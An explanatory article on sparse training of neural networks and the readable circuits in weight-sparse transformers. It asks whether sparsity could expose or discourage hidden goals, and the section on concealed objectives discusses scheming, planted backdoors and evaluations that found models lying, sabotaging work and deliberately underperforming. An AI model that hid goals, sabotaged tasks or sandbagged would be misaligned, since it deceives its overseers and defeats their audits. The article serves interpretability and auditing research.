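# Sparse training as a way to make AI models easier to inspect and hidden goals harder to keep

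## What is sparse training, and what could it have to do with hidden goals?

Sparse training means training a neural network so that most of its weights or activations are exactly zero. Weights are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, while activations are numbers the network computes afresh for every input. Engineers have deleted weights from networks for decades, mainly to make them smaller and cheaper. AI safety researchers became interested more recently. Some hope that people will be able to understand how a network with few connections works. Others have argued, mostly on theoretical grounds, that a network with little spare capacity has less room for a goal hidden from its developers. Evidence for one of these ideas may be irrelevant to the other.

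### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit uses this function and has weights 1.5 and −1, the inputs 2 and 1 give a sum of 3 − 1 = 2, so the activation is 2. With the same weights, the inputs 1 and 3 give a sum of 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, so the activation is 0.

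Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. This method calculates how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the unit should have produced 3 on the inputs 2 and 1, and let the error be half the squared difference. The slope of the error is −2 for the first weight and −1 for the second. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from its weight changes the weights to 1.7 and −0.9, which raises the output from 2 to 2.5.

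A large language model repeats this over billions of weights. Its developers choose the data and the rules of training, and they get whatever arrangement of weights lowers the error. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the usual outcome as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". A dense model is an ordinary network in which nearly all the weights are nonzero.

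Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers transform the information at each token. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it.

### Superposition and circuits

A network would be easy to read if each unit stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this ideal for an image classifier, where one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. Researchers call such units monosemantic. Many real units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

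A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping combinations of units to represent more concepts than it has units. For example, three concepts can share two units if concept A sets the units to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at equal angles. Multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in a concept's arrow and adding the results gives the reading for that concept. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a function that replaces negatives with zero removes the readings for B and C. When A and B occur together, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as about 0.5 instead of 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this error interference. Interference is tolerable if the concepts seldom occur together, but anyone who inspects the first unit alone will see it react to all three.

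Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse engineer neural networks, points out that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units for all its concepts. It also argues that superposition isn't inevitable, and that networks pack concepts together because ordinary designs allow it. Sparse training is one attempt to prevent this by limiting each unit to a handful of connections, so that a concept can't be spread thinly over hundreds of units.

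The other object of study is the circuit, a set of units (nodes) and the nonzero weights between them (edges) that together carry out one behaviour. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on image-recognition networks, describes a circuit that assembles a car from wheels and windows, and another that assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. To isolate a circuit, researchers prune the network, deleting units or weights until only those the behaviour needs are left. They check the result by ablation, which means switching a unit off, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing how the behaviour changes. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit computes its answer in the same way as the full model. A circuit can pass such checks and still be unfaithful, because it might reach the right answers by a route that the full model does not take.

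### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the network's weight matrices are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. Activation sparsity means that most of the network's internal units output exactly zero for any given input.

Sparse weights and sparse activations can each occur without the other. A layer with four inputs and four units has sixteen weights. If each unit has one positive weight, attached to a different input, and the other twelve weights are zero, then the weights are sparse, yet the input (1, 2, 3, 4) makes all four units active. If instead all sixteen weights are nonzero, and a rule keeps only the largest of the four outputs and sets the rest to zero, then the weights are dense, but at least three of the four activations are zero on every input.

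Researchers can also make weights and activations sparse at the same time. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights and about 1 in 4 activations were nonzero. Sparser weights also tended to make the residual stream sparser. The researchers used a statistical measure of sparsity there because residual stream values are rarely exactly zero. So although weight and activation sparsity are defined separately, they may well occur together in a trained model.

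Gao and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense, even though most of their weights are unused at any moment. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. The unused weights are not zero, and the next input may use them.

### L0, L1 and top-k

This work repeatedly uses two measures of a list of numbers. L0 counts the nonzero entries, and L1 adds up the absolute values. For the list 3, 1, 0.4, L0 is 3 and L1 is 4.4.

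L0 is what people mean by sparsity, but it is hard to minimise with gradient descent, which needs a slope. If the 0.4 drops to 0.39, or even to 0.01, L0 is still 3. It changes only when a value reaches exactly zero, where it jumps. Everywhere else its slope is zero, which, as Barez and colleagues explain, gives training no useful signal about which way to move. L1 does have a slope. Moving from 0.4 to 0.39 lowers it by 0.01, and the pull towards zero is as strong on a value of 3 as on a value of 0.4.

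That even pull has a side effect. Suppose a method replaces each value *x* with a new value *z*, and chooses *z* to minimise half the squared change plus an L1 penalty of 0.5:

½(*z* − *x*)² + 0.5|*z*|

For positive *z*, the slope of this expression is *z* − *x* + 0.5, which is zero at *z* = *x* − 0.5. So 3 becomes 2.5 and 1 becomes 0.5. For 0.4 the formula gives a negative number, but the expression already rises as *z* increases from zero, so the best choice is exactly 0. The penalty therefore shrinks the larger values and sets the small one to zero.

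The top-k rule keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the list becomes 3, 1, 0.

| | Values | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 3, 1, 0.4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| After an L1 penalty of 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After top-2 | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Top-k keeps a preset number of values and leaves them unchanged. If all three values mattered on some input, top-2 would still discard one, whereas an L1 penalty lets the number kept vary with the input. When researchers apply top-k to weights, they rank them by absolute value, since a large negative weight matters as much as a large positive one.

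L1 can also fall without the activations becoming sparser. Halving the three activations to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2 and doubling the weights that multiply them leaves the output unchanged and lowers L1 from 4.4 to 2.2, but L0 is still 3. Barez and colleagues describe this problem in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that convert a model's activations into a longer, mostly zero list of features. The usual remedy there is to hold the size of the outgoing weights constant.

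### Concealed objectives and their stand-ins

A concealed objective is a goal that a model pursues, or would pursue given the chance, but does not reveal in its behaviour during training and testing. Scheming is behaving well in training in order to keep such an objective or to pursue it later. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes it as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. Scheming is hard to rule out because training and testing both rely on behaviour, and a schemer and an honest model could behave the same way in both. But they would differ internally. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that a schemer has to reason from a long-term aim to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and has to keep checking whether to stop cooperating yet.

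It is uncertain to what extent current models have hidden goals. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found lying, sabotage of useful work and deliberate underperformance in several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3. These covert acts occurred in test scenarios and do not show that any model had a lasting hidden goal.

To test whether a method removes or exposes hidden goals, experimenters need models that certainly contain one, so they plant something similar. They usually choose a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a backdoored model might write sound code until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, compares the trigger to whatever clue would let a schemer recognise that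 it has left training. Both the backdoored model and the schemer look normal on ordinary inputs.

ARC acknowledges that the analogy has limits. An adversary inserts a backdoor on purpose, whereas a scheming model would come out of ordinary training. A schemer's trigger would also depend on its own reasoning about its situation, which is harder to imitate than a fixed phrase. Planted behaviours can also be too easy to uncover. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours such as secret political loyalties, and many of the models disclosed them when asked. The researchers had to train the models further not to disclose these behaviours before they were a reasonable test for auditors.

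There is some evidence that trigger-dependent misbehaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient while the rest were harmless. When asked what to do when bored on a road trip, the model gave no misaligned answers. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The recipes linked fish with harm, but nobody had trained the model to give bad advice about leisure. This makes backdoors look less contrived as a test case, although nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was reasoning about who was watching, as a schemer would.

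### The selection claim and the inspection claim

The selection claim is that sparse training makes a model less likely to learn or keep a hidden goal. The inspection claim is that sparse training makes whatever the model has learned easier to find and understand. Either claim could be true without the other. Sparse models might acquire hidden goals as often as dense ones do, but in a form an auditor could spot, or they might acquire fewer and be just as hard to interpret.

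The claim that sparse training makes models easier to inspect and the claim that it makes hidden goals harder to keep have different origins. OpenAI's work concerns the first. OpenAI says its motive is understanding, and it lists early warning of "unsafe or strategically misaligned behavior" among the uses of interpretability. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models to explain how a dense model handles narrow subjects such as deception or goal-seeking. They propose this as a way to examine deception and take no position on whether sparsity would prevent it.

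The selection claim comes from alignment theory. In the 2018 post *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent with its own goals. (A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, not the kind of circuit that researchers extract from trained models.) The idea was that a smaller circuit could skip the agent's reasoning about whether to cooperate and just do the task. Even if that were right, it would apply only to the smallest possible circuit, and gradient descent with a limit on nonzero weights is not guaranteed to find that circuit. It is also unclear whether such a limit would make hidden goals less likely or more likely. ARC warns that many regularizers (added training pressures that favour some solutions over others) might favour deception, because goal-directed reasoning is a general strategy that serves many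 tasks.

To test the selection claim, an experimenter would need a training setup in which concealed objectives sometimes arise, and would run it many times with dense and with sparse models. A lower rate of concealed objectives among the sparse models would support the claim, provided that they were as capable as the dense ones. Carlsmith observes that some ways of putting scheming at a disadvantage come close to "use less capable models in general", and a sparse model that schemes less because it can do less of everything would not show that sparsity helps. A weaker test is to take a backdoored model, make it sparse, and check whether the backdoor disappears while ordinary skills survive. The result would bear on whether a network keeps a hidden behaviour, but is only weak evidence of whether it would have learned one.

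To test the claim that sparse models are easier to inspect, an experimenter would plant the same behaviour in dense and sparse models of equal ability and give them to auditors who do not know the trigger. The claim would be supported if the auditors found the behaviour more often, or faster, in the sparse models without raising more false alarms. Small, tidy circuits for harmless tasks are encouraging but indirect evidence. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori argues that such circuits may be unfaithful, which would make them weaker evidence.

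If auditors search a sparse model and find no hidden objective, sparse training may have kept the objective out, or the auditors may have missed it. To find out which, the experimenter also has to try the trigger on the sparse model and see whether the behaviour still occurs.

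## How is a weight-sparse transformer trained, and what do its circuits look like?

The main evidence that sparse models are easier to inspect comes from small language models that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. The models closely resemble OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token, and they take in at most 256 tokens at a time. Two of OpenAI's larger models wrote the training data, which consisted of 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. The researchers hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits appear even in small models, but they didn't check whether it did.

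### Zeroing the smallest weights after every update

Each training step starts with an ordinary update using AdamW, a common version of gradient descent that adjusts the size of each weight's change according to that weight's recent slopes. The researchers then apply the top-k rule to each weight matrix, so that every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. They also apply the rule to biases (constants that a unit adds to its sum) and embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens when they enter the model).

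For example, suppose a matrix has four weights and only two may be nonzero. Before the step they are 0.9, −0.3, 0 and 0, and the update changes them to 0.8, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The rule keeps 0.8 and 0.2 and zeroes the others, so the third connection replaces the second. The third weight could change because the researchers calculate slopes for all the weights, including those at zero. But a zeroed weight starts each step from zero, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than a weight that would otherwise be kept. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method could be improved to search more efficiently among possible sets of connections.

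Training begins with a dense model. The number of nonzero weights then falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. Starting dense makes sense because the initial weights are random, so their sizes don't indicate which connections will be useful. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) provides earlier evidence for this approach. Networks trained from the start with only the connections that had survived pruning performed worse than networks that became sparse during training.

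Sparser models also need larger steps during training. Gao and colleagues multiply the step size by 1/√L0, so a hundredfold cut in the number of nonzero weights makes the steps ten times larger. They apply this scaling on top of the usual schedule, in which steps grow briefly and then shrink. Without the scaling, gradually removing weights brought no benefit. A programming error also made the embeddings and biases go abruptly from dense to sparse midway through training. Correcting it made the models very slightly less capable and less interpretable, so the researchers left the error in.

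### Other changes to the model

The models also have mildly sparse activations. Whenever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, a top-k rule keeps only the quarter of values with the largest magnitude. The rule doesn't apply to the residual stream itself. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

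A second change is to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before rescaling. For the list 4, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 1, so subtracting it gives 3, −1, −1, −1, and the three zeros become nonzero. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. For the same list this is 2, so the result is 2, 0, 0, 0. A zero in the residual stream therefore still means that nothing is there when a layer reads it. The researchers can also merge RMSNorm's learned scaling factors into neighbouring weights without changing how many weights are nonzero.

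The bigram table is deliberately dense. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, which raises or lowers the score of the second token when the first has just occurred. Much of predicting code depends on such pairs (an opening bracket often follows "print"), and without the table the few nonzero weights would have to encode these frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table holds about 4.2 million numbers, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the sparsest setting in the paper's main comparison of model sizes. The table does little harm to interpretability because each entry has an obvious meaning, but the "1 in 1,000" figure describes only the rest of the model.

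Gao and colleagues also make the top-k rule leave every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. They wanted fewer dead neurons, which no longer do anything, but many neurons died anyway. They now have doubts about this minimum, reporting that it worsens the model's predictions, has an unclear effect on interpretability, and may keep useless neurons alive. Those neurons would make a random sample look harder to understand than it should.

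### Top-k compared with a smooth penalty

Top-k limits L0 by force. The alternative is to turn L0 into something that gradient descent can minimise, as Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, proposed. They multiply each weight by a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1. During training the gate is random:

gate = min(1, max(0, *s*))

Here *s* is a random number from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, such as −0.1 to 1.1. Whenever *s* falls below zero the gate is exactly 0, which switches the weight off. Training adjusts a parameter that makes low or high values of *s* more likely, and the penalty is proportional to the expected number of weights that are switched on:

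penalty = *λ* × (sum over all weights of the probability that the gate is not 0)

The constant *λ* sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Unlike L0, the probability that a gate is on changes smoothly. With Louizos and colleagues' example settings, a gate has a 77% chance of being on when its parameter is 0 and a 31% chance when it is −2. Lowering the parameter gradually between these values gradually lowers the penalty. Unlike an L1 penalty, this penalty doesn't shrink the weights that remain.

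Gao and colleagues tested this method against top-k on a small language-modelling task. They first had to modify it, because a strong penalty tended to switch off all the model's weights and stop it from learning. Even with the changes, the method gave slightly higher prediction error than top-k at every level of sparsity.

This agrees with what Gale and colleagues found in English-to-German translation. The smooth penalty and another sophisticated method did best at low and moderate sparsity, but removing the smallest weights did best at high sparsity. Across hundreds of runs on an image-recognition network, the smooth penalty either removed no weights or left a network that did little better than guessing. Gale and colleagues tested up to 98% zeros, and Gao and colleagues' sparsest models have about 99.9%, so removing the smallest weights is a reasonable choice for those models. Both comparisons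 measured how well the models performed, so they don't show which method produces circuits that are easier to read.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Even 0.9 million weights are too many to read one by one, so Gao and colleagues prune the model to isolate the circuit for one narrow task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to decide from a file's name whether the program should open it for reading or writing. The prompts come in pairs with different right answers. In the quotation task, the two prompts differ only in the opening mark.

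The nodes of a circuit are as small as possible. A node can be a single neuron, one channel of an attention layer, or a layer's read from or write to one channel of the residual stream. The residual stream is a list of 2,048 numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

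To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers give each node a number between −1 and 1, which keeps the node if positive and deletes it if negative. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, while the model's weights stay fixed, to minimise the task error plus a penalty for every node kept. An on/off switch has no useful slope, for the same reason that L0 has none, so the researchers treat the switch as a smooth S-shaped curve when calculating slopes.

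The researchers freeze a deleted node at its average activation over the training data, so it still makes its typical contribution but carries no information about the prompt. They keep the same nodes for all prompts and tokens, which gives one circuit for the whole task. Gao and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods whose circuits depend on the input.

Finally, the researchers search for the number of nodes that gives a task loss of exactly 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores, because deleting so much of the network tends to make its confidence wrong. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general. The procedure needs a lot of tuning, so they run it 256 times for each combination of model and task, and the early attempts are usually poor.

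### Circuits a sixteenth of the size

The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across the tasks, whatever task loss the researchers chose as the target. However, the sparse model needs far more computing power to reach the same ability.

Part of the gap may arise because Gao and colleagues measure circuit size by counting edges. If two circuits have the same number of nodes, the one in the dense model will have more edges because nearly all of that model's weights are nonzero. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because jacob_drori counted nodes instead on three English-language tasks and found that the sparse models had smaller circuits on two of them. On the third, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

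A small circuit would mean little if the rest of the model could do the task just as well without it, so Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They froze the nodes in the circuit and left everything else intact. Performance on the task collapsed, even though the circuit was a tiny fraction of the network. Together, the two tests show that the circuit is enough to do the task and that the model can't do it properly without the circuit. They don't show whether the circuit is faithful, which is the main doubt about the pruning method.

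### Closing a string

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of one researcher's work. They chose the tasks because their circuits looked simple, so the results show what the method can do at its best. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, which accompanies the released weights, the quotation circuit comes from an older model with 118 million total weights, trained somewhat differently. The other two come from a model with 475 million.

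The quotation circuit depends on attention. An attention layer contains many heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. To update the current token, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token so far, which gives each one a score. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the values are the information it takes.

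Suppose the prompt is a print statement with an unfinished string that began with a double quotation mark. The circuit works as follows.

1. The embedding of the opening mark writes to the residual stream. Double and single marks use different channels.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects double marks and another detects single marks. Their outputs go to two further channels. One channel is positive after either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks in general. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
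3. Several layers later, an attention head uses the general detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is the same positive number at every token. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type to the current token.
4. The copied value goes to one last residual channel. A positive value raises the score of the closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the closing single mark.

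To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose the query is 6 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The score is then 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of the others. The head converts scores to shares by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the opening mark gets 403/(403 + 20), or about 95%. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, and the values elsewhere are 0, the head outputs 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single one, and the words inside the string have almost no effect.

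The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. The nodes are two reads and two writes by the MLP layer, the two neurons, two reads by the attention layer, one channel each for the query, key and value, and the final write. Six of the edges lead into or out of the neurons. The other three connect the detector to the key, the type to the value, and the value to the last channel. OpenAI reports that deleting all nine edges makes the model fail at the task.

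The researchers also checked parts of this account on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training data raised the prediction error by less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did, so treating it as constant is a fair simplification. As the account predicts, the last channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this channel as a good example, and that only some of the circuit's nodes are as clearly monosemantic.

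### Counting brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to finish a Python list. A flat list needs one closing square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two. The model therefore has to track how deeply the list is nested, and the researchers are "reasonably confident" that it does so by taking an average.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, an attention head combines these into a single value that is high at opening brackets. The head's queries are close to zero, so all tokens get nearly equal scores and the head averages the value over the whole prompt. It writes the average to a channel that represents nesting depth. A second head, in layer 4, converts the depth into a yes-or-no signal. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that takes a share of the attention that would otherwise go to the tokens. When the depth is low,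 the sink takes nearly all of the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the depth is high enough, the tokens get more attention than the sink, and the head's output makes the model close two brackets.

An average is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the value is 1 at opening brackets and 0 elsewhere, and the prompt has 20 tokens. A flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. The circuit should then make two kinds of mistake:

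| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing an opening bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 2 (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues observed both mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the unpruned model closed it with only one bracket, and its errors tracked the decline in the depth channel's value.

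This is stronger evidence than the pruning results. The researchers optimised the circuit to do well on the task's own prompts, so its success there is partly guaranteed, but pruning didn't guarantee that it would predict mistakes on different prompts. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. This suggests that dense models may count in a similar way, though other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

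This circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified. In the full model, an attention layer between the two heads also writes to the depth channel and seems to amplify the first head's signal. The researchers removed that layer from the circuit and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. They did something similar with a later MLP layer. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the extra attention layer was really redundant. When they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the first head's, plus a constant, the prediction error rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed it completely. This approximation therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what the extra layer does on this channel.

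### Tracking a variable's type

Gao and colleagues explain the third circuit in less detail. In this circuit's task, a program creates a variable called "current", either as a set (a Python collection with no duplicates) or as an empty string. Many tokens later the variable's name appears again, and the model has to predict whether the program will add an element to the set or append text to the string.

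The later mention contains only the variable's name, while its type is given at the token where the program created it. The model appears to connect the two with two attention heads. When the variable is created, a head in layer 4 copies its name onto the token that gives the type. At the later mention, a head in layer 6 attends to the token that carries the same name and copies the type from it. The researchers say they "believe" that the model does this, but they express more confidence about the quotation circuit.

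### Could someone read a circuit without knowing the task?

In all three cases the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it. An auditor searching for a concealed goal would have neither, and would have to start from individual units, work out what they respond to, and follow their edges through the network. Gao and colleagues think this could be possible in principle, partly because units they picked at random seemed somewhat interpretable. To estimate how hard it would be, they counted all the edges connecting each circuit's main components to the rest of the network.

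| Circuit | Components counted | Edges | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The researchers are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Counting brackets, parts left out of the simplified circuit | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 more | Probably difficult |
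| Tracking a variable's type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The quotation circuit's components have about ten edges each. Someone who didn't know the task would need to find out what the other 32 edges do, or show that they don't matter, which is manageable. For brackets, the total is 1,500 edges, though the simplified circuit has only four. Most of the 1,500 belong to components that the researchers could leave out only because they had prompts for testing what the task required.

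## What do top-k activations and L1 penalties change inside a model?

Tracing a circuit without task data has to start from individual units, so it helps if each unit responds to one recognisable concept. Weight-sparse training aims for this by limiting connections. An older approach limits how many units are active at once, using a top-k rule, an L1 penalty or a specially designed activation function. This makes many more units easy to label, but it doesn't always stop a layer from mixing concepts.

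### Why few active units should favour one concept per unit

Suppose a layer of four units can represent a concept as either (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Later layers can read both equally well by using each list's own entries as weights, since multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives 1 in both cases. But L0, the number of nonzero entries, is 1 for the first list and 4 for the second, and L1, the sum of absolute values, is 1 and 2. A top-1 rule leaves the first list intact and keeps only a single 0.5 from the second, so the second list's reading drops from 1 to 0.25 with the same weights. Both top-k activations and L1 penalties therefore favour giving the concept its own unit.

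This explains why a concept should use few units, but a unit may still carry more than one concept. If two concepts never occur together, a shared unit is just as sparse as two separate ones, since only one unit is active either way. If they often occur together, sharing is sparser. When both are present at strength 1, two separate units have a total L1 of 2, while a single unit for the pair can represent both with an activation of 1.41. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows, under simplified assumptions, that sparse autoencoders merge concepts that occur together because this reduces their error within a sparsity limit. It concludes that better designs and training methods aren't enough, and that the choice of training data matters too.

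Concepts can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, even when a layer has enough neurons for every concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Random starting weights can align several concepts with the same neuron, and pressure towards sparsity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

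A sparsity limit should work better in a wide layer. If only 8 of 8,192 units may be active on each token, the average unit is active on at most about 1 token in 1,000. Such a unit can't respond to several common concepts, though it could respond to several rare ones.

### L1 penalties in toy models

Toy Models of Superposition (2022) shows that adding a simple L1 penalty on the hidden activations to the training error can remove superposition in small networks, though it raises the error. The penalty eliminates concepts that reduce the error by less than their activations add to the penalty, especially concepts spread over several units. The researchers expected the error to rise a lot in real language models, which seem to represent a great many rare concepts in superposition. They also argued that a weak penalty should raise the error very little, because training without a penalty settles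 on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest error, and error changes very little near its lowest point.

Some evidence from toy models suggests that making units readable need not increase a network's error. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 concepts from a list of 64 numbers. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same error whether most of their neurons were monosemantic or polysemantic, and which kind they developed depended on the step size in training. In the network trained with the largest steps, 503 of the 512 concepts each had exactly one neuron of their own.

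The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. For example, a neuron with a bias of −0.5 stays at zero when weak interference adds up to 0.3, but activates when its own concept gives a sum of 1. Jermyn and colleagues found that starting all neurons with negative biases reliably produced monosemantic networks and worked about as well as penalising activations directly. But even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to many concepts, and on a harder task, negative biases weren't enough without further changes to the training settings.

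### Lowering an L1 penalty without simplifying anything

A network can also reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the weights that multiply them. Dividing every unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 cuts the penalty by 90%, but the network still computes the same function with the same units active. This works exactly for units that replace negative numbers with zero, because dividing such a unit's total input by 10 also divides its activation by 10.

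Besides the fixed outgoing weights of sparse autoencoders, several designs block or limit this rescaling. Most of the toy models reuse each unit's incoming weights as its outgoing weights, so dividing them by 10 would shrink the output a hundredfold. This may be one reason the L1 remedy worked there. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits the rescaling but doesn't prevent it, because the penalty grows as the outgoing weights do. Top-k and L0 depend on how many units are active. Rescaling one unit can change whether it is among the *k* largest, but it can't increase the number that top-k keeps.

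Normalisation can make the problem worse. A LayerNorm step after the activations scales them back up, so the penalty can fall without any change to the outgoing weights.

An L1 penalty on the weights themselves is harder to evade. If a unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4, their L1 norm is 5. Doubling the first and halving the second lowers the total to 4, but repeating the step raises it back to 5. For a single pair of weights, rescaling can't bring the total below twice the square root of their product.

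The difference between penalising weights and penalising activations also matters for hidden goals. An activation penalty has no effect on a unit that stays at zero. If a backdoor depends on a unit that is active only after a trigger, and the trigger doesn't appear during sparse training, that unit adds nothing to the L1 penalty and isn't among the top *k*. Its nonzero weights would still count towards a limit on weights. By contrast, a schemer that has to keep reasoning about whether to cooperate would use active units during training. Sparse activations might therefore discourage scheming to some extent without affecting a dormant backdoor. This is inferred from how the penalties work and is not an experimental result.

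### The Softmax Linear Unit

The largest test of an activation function designed for readable neurons came from the AI company Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that MLP neurons apply to their sums. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's sum by its share of the layer's total, calculated in the same way as an attention head's shares:

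SoLU(*xᵢ*) = *xᵢ* × e^(*xᵢ*) / (sum of e^(*xⱼ*) over all neurons *j*)

In SoLU, large values suppress small ones, and a concept spread over many neurons shrinks more than one represented by a single neuron. Most values become small but not exactly zero, so the activations are only approximately sparse.

By itself, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. With a LayerNorm step added after SoLU, models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

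To measure readability, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text that strongly activated it. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They examined 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

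Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well in deep models. The LayerNorm step may also account for some of the gains in smaller models. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

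SoLU was especially useful in the early layers, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

### Concepts hidden in weak activations

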